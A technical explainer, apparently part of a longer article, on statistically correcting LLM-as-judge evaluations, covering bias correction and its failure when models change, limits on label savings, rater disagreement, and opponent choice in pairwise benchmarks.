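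The first sum covers all *N* answers and the second only the labelled ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends this design because the team sets the selection probabilities and so knows them exactly. The estimate then stays valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly, as long as every answer has some chance of being selected. If the bank never labels conversations about mortgages, no weighting can reveal the judge's errors on them.

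The team can also save labels by giving a higher probability of human review to the kinds of answers that the judge scores unreliably. In Kim's calculations, this reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9% when the judge was good on one kind of answer and poor on the other, but by barely 2% when the difference was moderate. The usual formulas may not apply if the team chooses the next comparison based on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to that case.

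### When a correction goes stale

Suppose a new version of the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.85. The chatbot hasn't changed, and 67% of its answers are still good, but the judge passes only 58%. Correcting this with the old sensitivity and specificity gives (0.583 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 47%. The raw pass rate fell by 12 points and the corrected one by 20, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies the false drop.

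The table compares this with two changes in the answers. The last two columns show what the team would report if it kept its old correction.

| What changes | Truly good | Judge passes | Old sensitivity and specificity | Old mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| New version of the judge | 67% | 58% | 47% | 55% |
| Fewer good answers | 50% | 60% | 50% | 57% |
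| Bad answers become more convincing (specificity falls to 0.5) | 67% | 77% | 78% | 73% |

The new judge is the easiest case to fix. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the team can run it on the answers people have already labelled and calculate a new correction without any more human labels.

Lee and colleagues prefer sensitivity and specificity, despite the wider margins, because of the result in the third row. Teams often label answers once and then score later batches with a different share of good answers. A correction based on sensitivity and specificity stays accurate for those batches as long as the judge accepts good answers and rejects bad ones at the same rates as before.

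That assumption fails in the last row, which could happen if the chatbot started padding its wrong answers and the judge had a length bias. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining them. This helps with length, but the team has to know which feature of the answers matters.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that better coding agents write failed patches that are more convincing to language-model judges. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol judged patches that 35 configurations of one agent wrote for 250 software issues, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. Gemini passed between 7.5% and 95% of the failed patches, depending on the configuration. All three judges passed failed patches more often when the configuration was better overall, even when configurations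 were compared on the same issues.

Li then used the judges' error rates on an older configuration to correct the pass rate of its successor. Across 20 such pairs, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points without correction to 19.5 with it. Gemini's median error rates imply a *J* of about 0.25, so the correction roughly quadruples any mismatch between the two configurations. The 19.5 is imprecise, because in about a quarter of resamples *J* fell to zero or below for at least one pair. But the correction also increased the error for web agents, from 4.3 to 6.7 points, and Li showed that sampling noise couldn't explain that increase.

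An anchor set of old answers can't reveal this problem, so the team needs labels for the new chatbot's answers.

Sharing one correction between two models carries the same risk. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which was the right direction but overstated the gap. The judge's *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, against 0.38 for Qwen's.

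Fiedler therefore recommends reporting *J* for each model, and the difference in *J* between models, with intervals. These checks can reveal a bad correction but can't prove that a correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

### How much labelling a judge can save

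In the bank's example, PPI++ makes 200 labels as useful as 323 would be without a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method using random labels and pass-or-fail verdicts can do better without modelling how the scores depend on the question. Even with unlimited judge scores, the sample is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its actual size, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For the bank's judge, ρ² is 0.38 and the factor is 1.6.

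Their main theorem covers models that are at least as good as the judge evaluating them. If the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the labels.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge marks all ten wrong answers as wrong but also marks ten right ones as wrong. Half of the failures it reports are false, even though it agrees with the truth 90% of the time. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so the team would need 111 labels instead of 200.

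A judge can be more accurate than the model it evaluates, because checking an answer is often easier than writing it. Dorner and colleagues accept this, and their limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. However, a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger saving. The bank's judge agrees with people 83% of the time and only 67% of the chatbot's answers are good, so the theorem's limit of two doesn't apply, but the factor is still below two. In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor for pass-or-fail judging exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it was always below two.

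A judge could also report a probability instead of a verdict. Reporting probabilities always helped when Llama 3.1 405B judged MMLU answers, and the savings factor slightly exceeded two for the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. It stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5, as a second theorem for probabilities predicts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also found that continuous scores need far fewer labels than the sensitivity and specificity correction when the labelled and scored answers are alike. This finding compares two corrections, so it doesn't contradict the limit on savings over human labels alone.

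The most promising reply is to reuse what the team already knows about the judge. The theorem assumes that the team estimates the judge's error rates from the current sample. If the team already knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, it would need no new labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. But Li's results show that such knowledge can be unreliable when the answers come from a new model.

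Savings are even smaller when a team wants to know which of two versions is better. On the web-agent tasks, Li found an average factor of 1.64 for a single success rate but 1.30 for the difference between two agents. Two agents usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, which leaves less variation for the judge to predict. With 80 labelled coding tasks, the three newer judges narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as nine more labelled tasks would.

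### What the corrected average means when raters disagree

Both corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that labellers agree or that a fixed rule resolves their disagreements, and the choice of rule can change the result.

Suppose all five graders pass 60 of 100 answers, and only two of the five pass each of the other 40. If the label is the majority vote, the true pass rate is 60%. If it is the verdict of one grader chosen at random for each answer, the expected pass rate is 76%. A correction can estimate either figure, so the team has to choose one before collecting labels. A team that uses pooled labels makes this choice implicitly.

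The margin of error accounts for which answers were sampled, but usually not for which people graded them. If one severe grader labels the whole sample, the corrected average estimates that grader's pass rate, and more labels from the same person will make the estimate more precise without correcting for the severity.

### Choosing the opponent in pairwise judging

In pairwise judging, a corrected win rate still depends on the opponent. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval compare each model's answers with those of one fixed opponent. Researchers also call this opponent an anchor, which is different from an anchor set for checking the judge.

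*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 models as the opponent on the 750 queries of Arena-Hard-v2.0. The judges were DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 235B, Qwen3 8B and two sizes of GPT-OSS. For each judge, the paper compared the ranking obtained with each opponent with the ranking from all possible pairs.

Models of middling strength made the best opponents for ranking the others. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on comparisons with Gemma 3 27B had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the full ranking, so about 5 of the 231 model pairs were ordered differently. When the opponent was o3, the strongest model, tau was 0.818 and about 21 pairs differed. Agreement with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena ranged from 0.324 for o3 to 0.581 for Qwen3 32B.

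The strongest model, o3, is a poor opponent because it beats every other model on about 500 of the 750 queries, and these wins reveal little about which of the losers is better. Averaged over pairs of models, only 45% of queries gave the two models different verdicts against o3, compared with 61% against o3 Mini. If one model does better on 55% of the queries where the verdicts differ, detecting the difference reliably takes 617 such queries. That requires about 1,370 queries in total with o3 as the opponent and 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the 750 in the benchmark.

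An opponent that nearly always loses is uninformative for the same reason, and AlpacaEval's old reference answers probably lose nearly every comparison with the leading models of 2026. Correcting the judge's errors with human labels wouldn't make those comparisons more informative.
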